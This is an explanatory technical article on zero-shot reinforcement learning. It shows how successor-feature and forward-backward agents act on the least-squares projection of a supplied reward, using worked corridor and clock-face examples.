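# How zero-shot reinforcement learning replaces a supplied reward with its projection onto learned features

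## Agents that receive their reward only at test time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns to collect as much reward as possible. Ordinarily, someone specifies the reward before training, and the agent must train again for each new reward. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent first learns about its environment without a task. It receives a reward function only at test time and must act well on it straight away. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) allow only elementary computation at that point, with no planning or further learning. They measure performance against ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data with the reward labels filled in.

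An agent pretrained in this way holds a family of policies for one environment. Researchers call it a behavioural foundation model, by analogy with large pretrained language models. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) traces the term to a method for imitating behaviours from a few demonstrations, and applies it to pretrained controllers more generally. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses "zero-shot" broadly, for any new task or domain that the agent meets without practice. The methods below make the narrower assumption that the environment stays the same and only the reward changes.

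### States, rewards and returns

At each time step the environment is in some state $s$; for a walking robot, that might be its joint angles and velocities. The agent picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions given states. A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each state (it can also depend on the action, but most of this literature omits the action for simplicity).

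The agent cares about the long run, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r(s_1) + \gamma\, r(s_2) + \gamma^2 r(s_3) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. The Q-function $Q^\pi_r(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$.

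A policy is optimal for a reward if, in every state, it picks the action that its own Q-function for that reward ranks highest. Much of what follows relies on this classical fact.

### The successor measure

Take a toy house with a hall, a kitchen and a garden, and a policy that walks from the hall through the kitchen into the garden and stays there. Start in the hall, step towards the kitchen, and count the future visits to each room, discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$. The kitchen gets 1. The garden gets $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. The hall gets 0. These numbers are the policy's successor measure from that starting point: the expected discounted time it spends in each future state. They add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, as they always must. In general, for any set of states $X$,

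$$M^\pi(s,a,X) = \Pr(s_1 \in X) + \gamma\,\Pr(s_2 \in X) + \gamma^2\,\Pr(s_3 \in X) + \dots,$$

where the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$.

(Papers differ on whether the count begins with the current state or the next one. Nothing here turns on it.)

No reward appears in this definition. It describes where the policy goes, and a reward only says how much each place is worth, so to get the value of the policy one multiplies the two and adds up:

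$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s').$$

If each step in the garden gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0, the walk has a value of 9. If the reward is changed to 5 in the kitchen and -1 in the garden, the value is $5 - 9 = -4$. We can calculate this without sending the agent through the house again. The value is linear in the reward, so doubling the reward doubles the value, and the value of a sum of two rewards is the sum of their values.

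This linearity holds only for a fixed policy. When the reward is 5 in the kitchen and −1 in the garden, the best policy is to stay in the kitchen, which has a different successor measure and a value of 50. The best achievable value is a maximum of linear functions, one for each policy, so it is generally not linear in the reward. A successor measure therefore makes it easy to evaluate a policy on a new reward, but it leaves open how to find the right policy. Touati and colleagues point out a trivial but impractical solution, which is to list every possible reward to some precision and learn an optimal policy for each. The methods that follow are attempts at a more practical solution.

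### One policy, then a library of policies

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the finite-state version of this object, called the successor representation. He proposed that a learner should treat two states as similar to the extent that their successors are similar. He showed that temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction slightly towards the prediction made one step later, could learn this representation, and he illustrated it on a navigation task. The representation is recursive, since the discounted visits from one state are the next state plus $\gamma$ times the discounted visits from that next state.

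Before the reward arrives, the agent learns a table $M^\pi$ for a single policy $\pi$. Afterwards, it multiplies the table by the reward to get the values under $\pi$. It can then choose the action with the highest value, which improves on $\pi$, but the values are calculated as if the agent returns to $\pi$ after that one action. A table with an entry for every pair of states is also impossible when the states are continuous.

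Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the second difficulty and part of the first. They described states, or more exactly transitions between them, by a short list of $d$ features $\phi$, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi^\top w$. The successor features $\psi^\pi$ are then the expected discounted sums of those features along the policy's future path, and

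$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

For example, a producer may keep making the same goods while their prices change. The features $\phi$ are the quantities of each good and the weights $w$ are the current prices, so a price change means a new $w$ with the same successor features $\psi$. Dayan's table is the special case with one feature per state. Successor features obey the same kind of recursion as an ordinary value function, with $\phi$ in place of the reward, so any standard method for learning value functions can learn them.

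The house in the earlier example can be described by two features, indoors and outdoors. The walk to the garden has successor features $(1, 9)$, and a policy that stops in the kitchen has $(10, 0)$. If the reward is 5 indoors and $-1$ outdoors, taking the dot product of each policy's successor features with the weights $(5, -1)$ gives values of $-4$ and 50. But no weights can exactly represent a reward given in the kitchen and not in the hall, because both rooms have the same features.

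To choose among stored policies, Barreto and his co-authors proved a result they called generalised policy improvement. Given policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and their values on the new reward, let the agent act by

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

This policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, from every state. It can do strictly better than all of them because it can follow different policies in different parts of the environment. If each stored Q-function is off by at most $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Barreto and colleagues tested the scheme on a sequence of navigation tasks and on a simulated two-joint arm. The agent learns the successor features of $n$ policies beforehand, so after the reward arrives it only has to find $w$, compute $n$ inner products per action and take the maximum.

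This works well if the library contains suitable policies, but if its policies are mediocre, the best combination of them may be mediocre too.

### One policy for every task vector

The next step removed the fixed library. A reward of the form $\phi^\top z$ determines an optimal policy, so the same $d$ numbers that describe the reward can also serve as the name of the policy. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, fed this task vector $z$ into the network as an extra input. One network $\psi(s,a,z)$ then approximates the successor features of a continuum of policies, each of which follows

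$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a \psi(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

This definition is circular, because $\psi$ describes the policies and the policies are derived from $\psi$. Training repeatedly updates each from the other, using many values of $z$, until they agree. The product $\psi(s,a,z)^\top w$ is the value of the policy for $z$ on the task $w$, and $w$ can differ from $z$. Borsa and her co-authors could therefore apply generalised policy improvement over any set of task vectors. If the set contains only the training tasks, the method reduces to the earlier library method; if it contains only the new task, the method behaves like a universal value function, an older design that takes a task description as input and relies on the network to generalise. They demonstrated the combination on first-person navigation in a three-dimensional world, and *Robust Successor Features* (2026) still starts from the same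 formulation.

After the reward arrives, the agent computes $z$ and runs $\pi_z$ without consulting a library of stored behaviours. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines "zero-shot" in the strict sense by requiring that the computation needed to produce a policy should not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. Universal successor features meet this requirement, but generalised policy improvement over a growing library does not.

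For the features $\phi$, Borsa's group assumed that the agent could already recognise the relevant events, such as picking up an object or going through a door. An agent that pretrains without knowing its future tasks has no such list, so it needs another criterion for learning the features. Touati and colleagues compared ten ways of obtaining features, including autoencoders, models that predict the next state, and random features as a baseline, and the results depended heavily on the choice.

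### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, went back to the successor measure and learned that directly, so that the features come out of the same training as everything else. A forward-backward representation, FB for short, is a pair of maps. The forward map $F(s,a,z)$ takes a state, an action and a task vector; the backward map $B(s')$ takes a state; both return $d$ numbers. Training makes their inner product match the successor measure of every policy in the family, relative to the data distribution $\rho$, which is how often each state occurs in the training data:

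$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(ds'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

Roughly, $F$ summarises the future of a state and $B$ summarises the ways of reaching one. If the product of $F$ at one state and $B$ at another is large, the policy tends to get from the first state to the second.

A short argument explains why this yields good policies, and the whole subject depends on where that argument holds exactly. Suppose first that the match is perfect.

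- The value of $\pi_z$ on a reward $r$ is the successor measure times the reward, which is now $F(s,a,z)^\top \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}[B(s')\,r(s')]$.
- The expectation on the right is just a list of $d$ numbers. Call it $z_r$.
- Out of the whole family, pick the policy whose task vector is $z_r$. Its Q-function on $r$ is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$.
- By definition, $\pi_{z_r}$ chooses the action that maximises exactly this expression. It is therefore greedy with respect to its own Q-function, and so it is optimal for $r$.

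In a finite environment, a perfect match exists if $d$ exceeds the number of state-action pairs. In practice $d$ is far smaller, so the match is approximate. How far the "any reward" guarantee still holds in that case is a separate question.

Training uses only recorded transitions from a state $s$ and action $a$ to a next state $s'$, with no reward labels. Write $m_z(s,a,x)$ for the product of $F(s,a,z)$ and $B(x)$, which is the predicted amount of time that $\pi_z$ will spend in $x$, relative to how common $x$ is in the data. At each step the algorithm draws a transition, an unrelated state $x$ from the same data, and a random $z$. With $a' = \pi_z(s')$ as the policy's next action, it then lowers the loss

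$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m_z(s,a,x) - \gamma\, \bar m_z(s',a',x)\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[m_z(s,a,s')\big].$$

The bar marks a prediction from slowly updated copies of the networks, which are commonly used to keep such training stable. The first term makes predictions consistent over time by pushing the predicted visits to $x$ from the current state toward $\gamma$ times the predicted visits from the next state. The second term raises the prediction for the state that the transition reached. Every transition reaches some state, so the networks can learn from every transition, unlike an agent that depends on a rare reward. Another loss keeps the components of $B$ on a common scale and uncorrelated over the data.

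The original tests covered mazes, Ms. Pac-Man played from pixels, and a simulated robot arm. Two years later, Touati and colleagues compared FB with the successor-feature variants on 13 standard simulated tasks. With a good dataset, FB reached 85% of the score of supervised reinforcement learning.

Pretraining is reward-free only in the sense that nobody supplies a task. Each random $z$ already represents a task, and $\pi_z$ is trained to do well on it. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore classify both universal successor features and FB as "pseudo reward-free".

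### What happens at test time

Once someone supplies a reward, the procedure is short:

1. Draw a batch of states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ from the pretraining data and label each with its reward $r(s_i)$.
2. Compute the task vector. With FB, this is the average $z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$. With successor features, regress the labels onto the features $\phi(s_i)$ and take the coefficients.
3. Run $\pi_z$. The policy receives the current state and the same fixed $z$ at every step until the task changes.

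Implementations may also rescale $z$ to a standard length. This doesn't change which policy is best, because it only multiplies the reward by a positive constant.

A reward is most convenient as a formula or a piece of code, because a computer can then evaluate it on any number of stored states. If the task is to reach a particular goal state $g$, FB sets $z = B(g)$ and needs no batch. To handle a goal with forbidden states, Touati and Ollivier subtract a multiple of $B$ at each forbidden state. If nobody can write the reward down and the agent can only observe it in the environment, the agent has to explore again to gather labelled samples $(s_i, r_i)$. Those samples should follow the same distribution $\rho$ as the pretraining data, or the average needs a correction. Touati and his co-authors call this case few-shot and reserve "truly zero-shot" for a reward given as an explicit function.

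The most ambitious uses so far control humanoid bodies. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Motivo, an FB model trained to control a simulated human figure with 69 action dimensions. A user can prompt it with a reward, a target pose or a motion to imitate, and the test suite includes 45 reward functions. Labelling the states took about 7 seconds, computing the task vector took 3 seconds, and running the policy for a 300-step episode took 2 seconds. A planner with an oracle model of the environment needed at least half an hour for an episode of that length.

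Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1. They trained in simulation, then gave the real robot rewards for moving at a set speed, raising its wrists to a set height, or sitting and crouching. When they added the reward for walking backwards to the reward for raised arms, the robot did both. Adding rewards adds their task vectors because the average in step 2 is linear in the reward. The same arm-raising reward gave different task vectors and visibly different movements when it was averaged over different batches of stored states.

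Both humanoid systems add a fixed style objective to the basic method. During pretraining, a second network learns to distinguish the agent's movements from recorded human motion, and the policies are rewarded for moving like a human as well as for scoring well on $z$. BFM-Zero also penalises movements that might damage the hardware, such as running a joint to its limit.

Step 3 does not use the reward function once $z$ has been computed. The policy finished training before anyone wrote $r$, and the $d$ numbers in $z$ are all it receives about the task, so two rewards that compress to the same $z$ produce exactly the same policy. If a reward is a weighted sum of the learned features, $z$ can describe it completely. But $d$ numbers cannot describe every reward over a continuous state space. Given a reward they cannot describe, the agent still computes a $z$ and acts with apparent purpose,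 which raises the question of which reward $\pi_z$ is maximising.

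## How regression turns the supplied reward into another one

In an agent built on successor features, the policy $\pi_z$ learns during pretraining to maximise $\phi^\top z$, a weighted sum of base features. At test time, the user's reward only sets the weights $z$, and the policy still maximises that sum.

### The projection formula

The agent looks for the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the supplied reward, on average over the data. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the usual method, measures closeness by the squared difference:

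$$z = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[(r(s) - \phi(s)^\top w)^2\big].$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, which means that $\mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi\,(r - \phi^\top z)] = 0$. Solving for $z$ gives

$$z = \mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi\, r].$$

The last factor lists, for each of the $d$ features, the average of the feature times the reward. The matrix in front corrects for features that overlap or have different scales, and the agent can compute it before any reward arrives. If some features duplicate others, the matrix has no inverse. In that case, Tang, Feng and Liu (2022), in *Operator Deep Q-Learning*, suggest penalizing the size of the weights, which makes the answer unique.

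The regression splits the supplied reward into two parts:

$$r = \hat r + e, \qquad \hat r = \phi^\top z, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi\, e] = 0.$$

The policy $\pi_z$ maximises the projected reward $\hat r$. The residual $e$ is the rest of the supplied reward, and its average product with every feature is zero. The policy receives no information about $e$. In their survey of error bounds, Di Ventura and colleagues therefore count reward error as a source of loss separate from errors of inference and approximation.

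### Why many rewards share one policy

Each reward function can be pictured as a point in a space with one coordinate per state. The data define lengths and angles in this space. The squared length of a function $f$ is $\mathbb{E}_\rho[f^2]$, and two functions $f$ and $g$ are perpendicular if $\mathbb{E}_\rho[fg] = 0$. The span of the features is a flat $d$-dimensional surface through the origin. The projected reward $\hat r$ is the point on this surface closest to $r$, and the residual $e$ is the line between the two points, which is perpendicular to the surface. Pythagoras' theorem then gives $\mathbb{E}_\rho[r^2] = \mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat r^2] + \mathbb{E}_\rho[e^2]$.

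Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, points out that the resulting policy depends only on the fitted reward $\hat r$. Replacing the features with other independent linear combinations of them changes $z$ but not $\hat r$. He also supports weighting states by how often they occur in the data, because weighting all conceivable states equally would include many that may be irrelevant or physically unrealistic.

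All rewards with the same projection onto the features have the same $z$ and therefore get the same policy. A user can add any function perpendicular to the features to a reward, however large, without changing the agent's behaviour. In an environment with $n$ states and $d$ independent features, these functions form a space of $n - d$ dimensions.

If $r$ lies in the span of the features, then $e = 0$ and $\hat r = r$. Provided that pretraining succeeded, $\pi_z$ is then optimal for $r$, a guarantee that Touati and colleagues restate from the original work on universal successor features. The data distribution does not matter in this case, because a reward of the form $\phi^\top w$ gives $z = w$ whichever states the agent uses for the fit, as long as those states determine the weights. If $r$ lies outside the span, which point in the span is closest to $r$ depends on the data distribution.

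Labelling more states does not solve this. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), which proposes sparse features for zero-shot agents, splits the error of the fit into two terms. One comes from noise in the reward labels and shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of labelled states. The other depends only on how well the span can represent the reward, so it does not change with $N$.

### A corridor with a penalty at the end

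In a hypothetical example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. At each step, the agent moves one cell left or right or stays put. The user's reward is 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the first four cells and −1 in the last, so the best plan is to walk to cell 3 and stay there.

The agent has two features, a constant 1 and the cell number $x$. Each of cells 0 to 3 accounts for 24.75% of its data, and cell 4 for only 1%. The averages over these data are $\mathbb{E}[x] = 1.525$, $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 3.625$, $\mathbb{E}[r] = 1.475$ and $\mathbb{E}[xr] = 3.425$, and the projection formula becomes

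$$z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.525 \\ 1.525 & 3.625 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1.475 \\ 3.425 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.095 \\ 0.905 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The projected reward is therefore the straight line $0.095 + 0.905x$.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data | 24.75% | 24.75% | 24.75% | 24.75% | 1% |
| Supplied reward $r$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
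| Projected reward $\hat r$ | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.81 | 3.71 |
| Residual $e$ | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 | −4.71 |

This is a good fit by the usual standards of regression. It explains 82% of the variance in the supplied reward and is off by less than 0.2 on 99% of the data. But the fitted line keeps rising to the end of the corridor, so the policy that is optimal for it walks to cell 4 and stays there. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the user's reward, staying in cell 3 would earn a return of 30, but the agent moves to cell 4 and earns −10. If cell 4 were even rarer, at 0.1% of the data, the fit would explain 98% of the variance and the agent would behave the same way.

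The projected reward in each cell is a fixed weighted sum of the supplied rewards in all the cells. For cell 4, the weights on cells 0 to 4 are −0.47, 0, 0.47, 0.94 and 0.06. The projected reward in cell 4 therefore depends very little on the reward supplied for that cell and comes mostly from cell 3. Tang and colleagues derive weights of this kind for the values that successor features predict. They note that these linear weights can be negative, so raising the reward in one place can lower the predicted value elsewhere. In the corridor, adding 1 to the reward in cell 0 lowers the projected reward in cell 4 by 0.47.

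Increasing the penalty does not move the agent from cell 4 until the penalty passes 48.5. The slope of the line then turns negative, and the agent walks to cell 0 instead. No penalty makes it stop at cell 3, because the family contains no policy that does so. Adding a constant to every cell's reward does not change which policy is best, so only the sign of the slope matters, and the agent can only head right, head left or be indifferent.

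The projected reward also depends on the data distribution. If each cell holds 20% of the data, the slope is zero and the projected reward is 1 everywhere, so every policy has the same return under $\hat r$. With the same data, the reward 2, 1, 0, −1, 3 has the same projection, although it is highest in cell 4 and lowest in cell 3. If cell 4 holds more than 20% of the data and the rest is spread evenly over the other cells, the slope for the original reward is negative and the agent walks to cell 0.

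Adding a third feature that is 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, and pretraining the agent's policies on all three features, fixes the example. The supplied reward then equals $x$ minus 5 times the new feature, so the regression gives $z = (0, 1, -5)$ with zero residual, and the agent walks to cell 3 and stays there. This happens under any data distribution that includes cell 4 and at least two other cells.

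*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in general terms. Least squares favours the majority of states, so when the states with the highest reward are rare, it can give low-reward states a high projected reward and high-reward states a low one. It minimises the total error without constraining how the projected reward ranks the states. In the corridor, the cell with the lowest supplied reward has the highest projected reward.

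A similar problem arose with position features when Touati and colleagues tested successor features on reaching goals in a two-dimensional maze. None of the features learned by encoders led to good policies. They attribute this to the coordinates $(x, y)$ already describing a position well, which left the encoders nothing to improve. But a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ is a tilted plane whose highest point is always at an edge, so it cannot single out a goal in the interior. Features that describe the state well may therefore still be poor at expressing rewards.

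### A wrong reward can still give the right policy

Touati and colleagues conclude that the policies are exactly optimal only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards. This is best read as a limit on what anyone can guarantee in advance, because a policy can still be optimal for a reward outside the span, even though the projected reward differs from the supplied one somewhere. In the corridor with two features, any reward that rises from each cell to the next, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, has a projection with a positive slope. Almost none of these rewards is a straight line, but walking to cell 4 is the best policy for all of them and for their projections.

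The same paper describes a ring of $n$ states with two features, the cosine and sine of the position around the ring. These features are enough to reach any chosen state optimally, although a reward given only at that state is far outside their span. On a clock face with 12 states and uniform data, projecting a reward of 1 at three o'clock gives a smooth wave that peaks at 0.17 there and falls to −0.17 at nine o'clock. The agent still takes the shorter way round to three o'clock. The projected reward explains only 18% of the variance in the supplied one, compared with 82% in the corridor, where the agent ended up in the penalised cell. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy will be right.

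Tu and colleagues make the distinction precise by proving a bound on the lost return. The loss is zero if the projected reward $\hat r$ equals the supplied reward $r$. It is also zero if the policy for $\hat r$ visits each state as often as the optimal policy for $r$ does, even when the two rewards differ. Least squares directly optimizes only for the first condition. On the clock face, the second condition holds anyway because the features suit the environment and the task.

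### The case for projecting

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) gives a reason to use the projection besides its speed. Suppose rewards are drawn at random from a known distribution, the prior. The agent sees only the task vector $z$ computed from the reward, runs the policy assigned to that $z$, and is scored on the actual reward. The problem is to decide which policy to assign to each $z$ to maximize the expected return.

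Because the return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, the average return over all the rewards that share $z$ equals the return on their average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}_r \mid z\big] = V^{\pi}_{r_z}, \qquad r_z = \mathbb{E}[r \mid z],$$

where $V^\pi_r$ is the expected return of $\pi$ on the reward $r$. The best policy for $z$ is simply the optimal policy for $r_z$, the mean of all the rewards that $z$ could stand for. This holds for any prior and any way of computing $z$.

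To find $r_z$, the expected reward function given $z$, Ollivier considers a white-noise prior, in which the reward in each state is an independent Gaussian variable and a reward function has probability density proportional to $\exp(-\mathbb{E}_\rho[r^2]/2)$. Once $z$ is known, the reward must lie in the flat slice of reward functions whose projection onto the features is $\hat r$. The prior restricted to this slice is still Gaussian, and its mean is the point of the slice closest to the origin. Every point in the slice is $\hat r$ plus a residual orthogonal to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem the closest point is the one with no residual, which gives $r_z = \hat r = \phi^\top z$.

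Under this prior, the agent's usual behaviour is the best any agent could do with $z$ alone. $z$ gives no information about the residual, which is as likely to be positive as negative in any given state, so the best guess for it is zero. Ollivier presents the result as a justification for part of the successor-feature strategy, and notes that the strategy implicitly assumes white-noise rewards.

The result extends to other Gaussian priors. Each prior defines its own norm, and projecting the reward under that norm again gives the mean reward. One of Ollivier's examples is the Dirichlet prior, which favours rewards that change little from one state to the next. Under this prior, the squared norm of a reward $r$ is the average squared change in $r$ along a recorded step, plus a small multiple of $\mathbb{E}_\rho[r^2]$. An agent that uses this prior therefore gives more weight to fitting changes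 in the reward than to fitting its values.

The choice can reverse the agent's behaviour. In the corridor with two features, the supplied reward changes by +1, +1, +1 and −4 between neighbouring cells. If the recorded moves are spread evenly over the four pairs of neighbours and the small extra term is negligible, the fitted slope is the average of these changes, −0.25, and the agent walks to cell 0. If fewer than a fifth of the moves are between cells 3 and 4, the slope is positive again and the agent walks to the penalised cell. The smoother prior changes the substitute reward, but the agent still has no policy for stopping at cell 3.

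### Where the defence stops

The argument assumes that the policy depends on the reward only through $z$. In the intended use of zero-shot methods, the user knows the whole reward function and passes it to the agent, which then compresses it. Ollivier treats this compression as a concession to limited computation. His theorem identifies the best response to a summary of the reward, but it does not show that summarizing hurts performance only slightly, or that the policy is good for the particular reward the user specified. The user in the corridor specified −1 for cell 4, and good average performance over all the other rewards with the same projection is of no use to that user.

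The average reward in the corridor also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Ollivier notes in his paper on features that the white-noise model gives rewards more variance in states that the data cover less well. Cell 4 has 1% of the data, so its reward has a prior standard deviation of 10, compared with about 2 in each of the other cells. Given the $z$ computed above, the reward in cell 4 has a mean of 3.71 and a standard deviation of 9.7, while the reward in cell 3 has a mean of 2.81 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The agent chooses cell 4 because expected return depends only on the mean. An objective that also penalised variation in return across rewards would lead to a different choice. Ollivier shows in an appendix that such a penalty favours policies that spread their time over more states.

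Rewards that people write are not white noise either. A reward for running at a certain speed takes similar values at similar speeds, while white noise gives even neighbouring states unrelated rewards. A smooth Gaussian prior fits such tasks better, but the proof then requires the projection that matches that prior, which generally differs from ordinary least squares. The two coincide for Gaussian priors under which the part of the reward inside the span is independent of the part outside it. This condition depends on the features, so it has to be checked for each set. The theorem also takes the features as given, and choosing them by the same criterion can produce very narrow ones.

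The defence fails completely when every task is to reach a single goal state, with no reward anywhere else. Ollivier points out that if every state has different features, then $z$ identifies the goal exactly. Only one reward is then compatible with $z$, so the mean reward $r_z$ is that reward, not its projection. In the corridor with uniform data, for example, a reward of 5 in a single cell gives slopes of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for goals in cells 0 to 4, so the slope identifies the goal. An agent trained on such goals could interpret 0.5 as "go to cell 3 and stop". The successor-feature agent treats 0.5 as the slope of a reward, so it walks through cell 3 and on to cell 4.

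## Whether forward-backward representations avoid the projection

Touati and Ollivier presented forward-backward representations (FB) as a way to get the optimal policy for any reward specified later, without choosing base features in advance. If that held in practice, the substitute reward would be a problem for only one family of methods, and switching to FB would solve it.

### What an exact match requires

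The claim comes from their Theorem 2, which makes the earlier argument for FB precise. Write $m^{\pi}(s,a,x)$ for the density of the successor measure relative to the data distribution. Suppose that

$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(x) = m^{\pi_z}(s,a,x)$$

holds exactly for every $s$, $a$, $x$ and $z$. Then the task vector $z_r = \mathbb{E}_\rho[rB]$ selects an optimal policy for any bounded reward $r$.

The exact match is a strong condition, though, because it implies that the $d$ numbers in $z_r$ determine the Q-function of $r$ under every policy in the family. The Q-function in turn determines the reward. In their paper it includes the current step, so subtracting $\gamma$ times the expected Q-value one step later leaves the current reward. Two different rewards therefore can't share a $z_r$. A reward over $n$ state-action pairs consists of $n$ free numbers, and a linear map can keep all such rewards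 distinct only if it returns at least $n$ numbers. The features in $B$ must then span every possible reward, so projecting onto them changes nothing. Theorem 2 covers all rewards because its condition already makes every residual zero.

In a finite environment, one feature per state-action pair is enough for an exact match. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Proposition 1) that no smaller $d$ is enough. The five-cell corridor with its three actions would need 15 features, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. A larger neural network does not help, because it computes the same $d$ outputs more accurately but does not add more. Touati and Ollivier concede in an appendix that their theorem is "somewhat spurious" in continuous spaces for this reason.

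Fewer features are needed if the user knows in advance that rewards will depend on only part of the state. $B$ can then take just that part as input, while $F$ still takes the full state. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier trained $B$ on the player's position alone, which has 148 reachable values, so 148 features would be enough to represent any reward over positions exactly. Their agent navigated successfully with about 100 features.

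### The implicit reward

When $d$ is too small, training can only bring $F^\top B$ as close to $m$ as possible. Touati and Ollivier work out where that leads if $B$ stays fixed and $F$ fits as well as it can for each $z$. For each starting pair $(s,a)$, the entries of $F(s,a,z)$ are then the coefficients of a least-squares regression with $m^{\pi_z}(s,a,\cdot)$ as the target and the components of $B$ as the predictors. At the minimum,

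$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]\,F(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}_\rho\big[B\,m^{\pi_z}(s,a,\cdot)\big] = \psi(s,a,z),$$

where $\psi$ denotes the successor features of $B$ under $\pi_z$. Solving for $F$ and multiplying by $z$ gives

$$F(s,a,z)^\top z = \psi(s,a,z)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]^{-1} z.$$

The right-hand side is the Q-function of $\pi_z$ for the reward

$$\hat r(x) = B(x)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]^{-1} z.$$

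Since $\pi_z$ is greedy for this Q-function, it is optimal for $\hat r$. Substituting $z = \mathbb{E}_\rho[rB]$ turns $\hat r$ into the projection formula for successor features, with $B$ in place of $\phi$. FB runs no regression at test time because pretraining has already built the regression into $F$.

Suppose an FB agent in the corridor had the features $B = (1, x)$. Its task vector for the reward 0, 1, 2, 3, −1 would be $(1.475, 3.425)$, compared with $(0.095, 0.905)$ for the successor-feature agent. The implicit reward is the same rising line, so the FB agent also walks to the penalised cell. A real FB agent learns its own $B$, but the formula applies to any features it learns.

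Touati and colleagues added a loss that directly trains $F^\top z$ as the Q-function of this reward, $\hat r$, and they remark that the contrast between the two methods is "not as stark as it looks". *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) goes further and uses one notation for both, in which every reward seen in pretraining has the form $\phi^\top z$.

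The first FB paper already listed this consequence among its limitations: "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." In the corridor with uniform data and $B = (1, x)$, the reward 2, −1, −2, −1, 2 is uncorrelated to $B$, so its task vector is $(0, 0)$. Every action then has the same predicted value, and under the randomised policies of the original experiments the agent acts uniformly at random. In practice $z$ is averaged over a finite batch of states, so it would be small and arbitrary instead of exactly zero. If an implementation rescales $z$ to a standard length, the agent would pursue an arbitrary task determined by this sampling noise.

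The derivation assumes a fixed $B$, data that cover every state, and an $F$ flexible enough to reach its optimum for every $z$. Actual training adjusts $F$ and $B$ together, and one network has to generalise across all task vectors. So the learned policy can be suboptimal even for $\hat r$, the reward it is trained to maximise.

### What the error guarantee is worth

Touati and Ollivier also proved a guarantee for imperfect training. Take the policy selected by $z_r$, and suppose that from every state and action

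$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\big|F(s,a,z_r)^\top B(x) - m^{\pi_{z_r}}(s,a,x)\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Then the policy's return is within $3\varepsilon\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal return, where $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the reward. The prediction error has to be small for every starting point, but only on average over the destinations $x$.

For comparison, no policy can lose more than $2\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, because each reward lies between $-\|r\|_\infty$ and $\|r\|_\infty$. The guarantee therefore improves on this bound only if $\varepsilon$ is below 2/3. The density averages $1/(1-\gamma)$ over the data, which is 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$. At that discount, the average error must be below about 3% of the average density for the theorem to rule out even the worst possible policy.

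In continuous spaces, the condition can fail. If the count includes the current state, the density has an infinite spike at that state, which no finite sum of features can match. Touati and Ollivier also give a version that compares the two measures by their averages of smooth functions. The bound then becomes $3\varepsilon\max(\|r\|_\infty, \|r\|_{\text{Lip}})/(1-\gamma)$, where $\|r\|_{\text{Lip}}$ is the steepest rate at which the reward changes. That rate is infinite for a penalty that switches on at a boundary, so the bound is also infinite and gives no guarantee.

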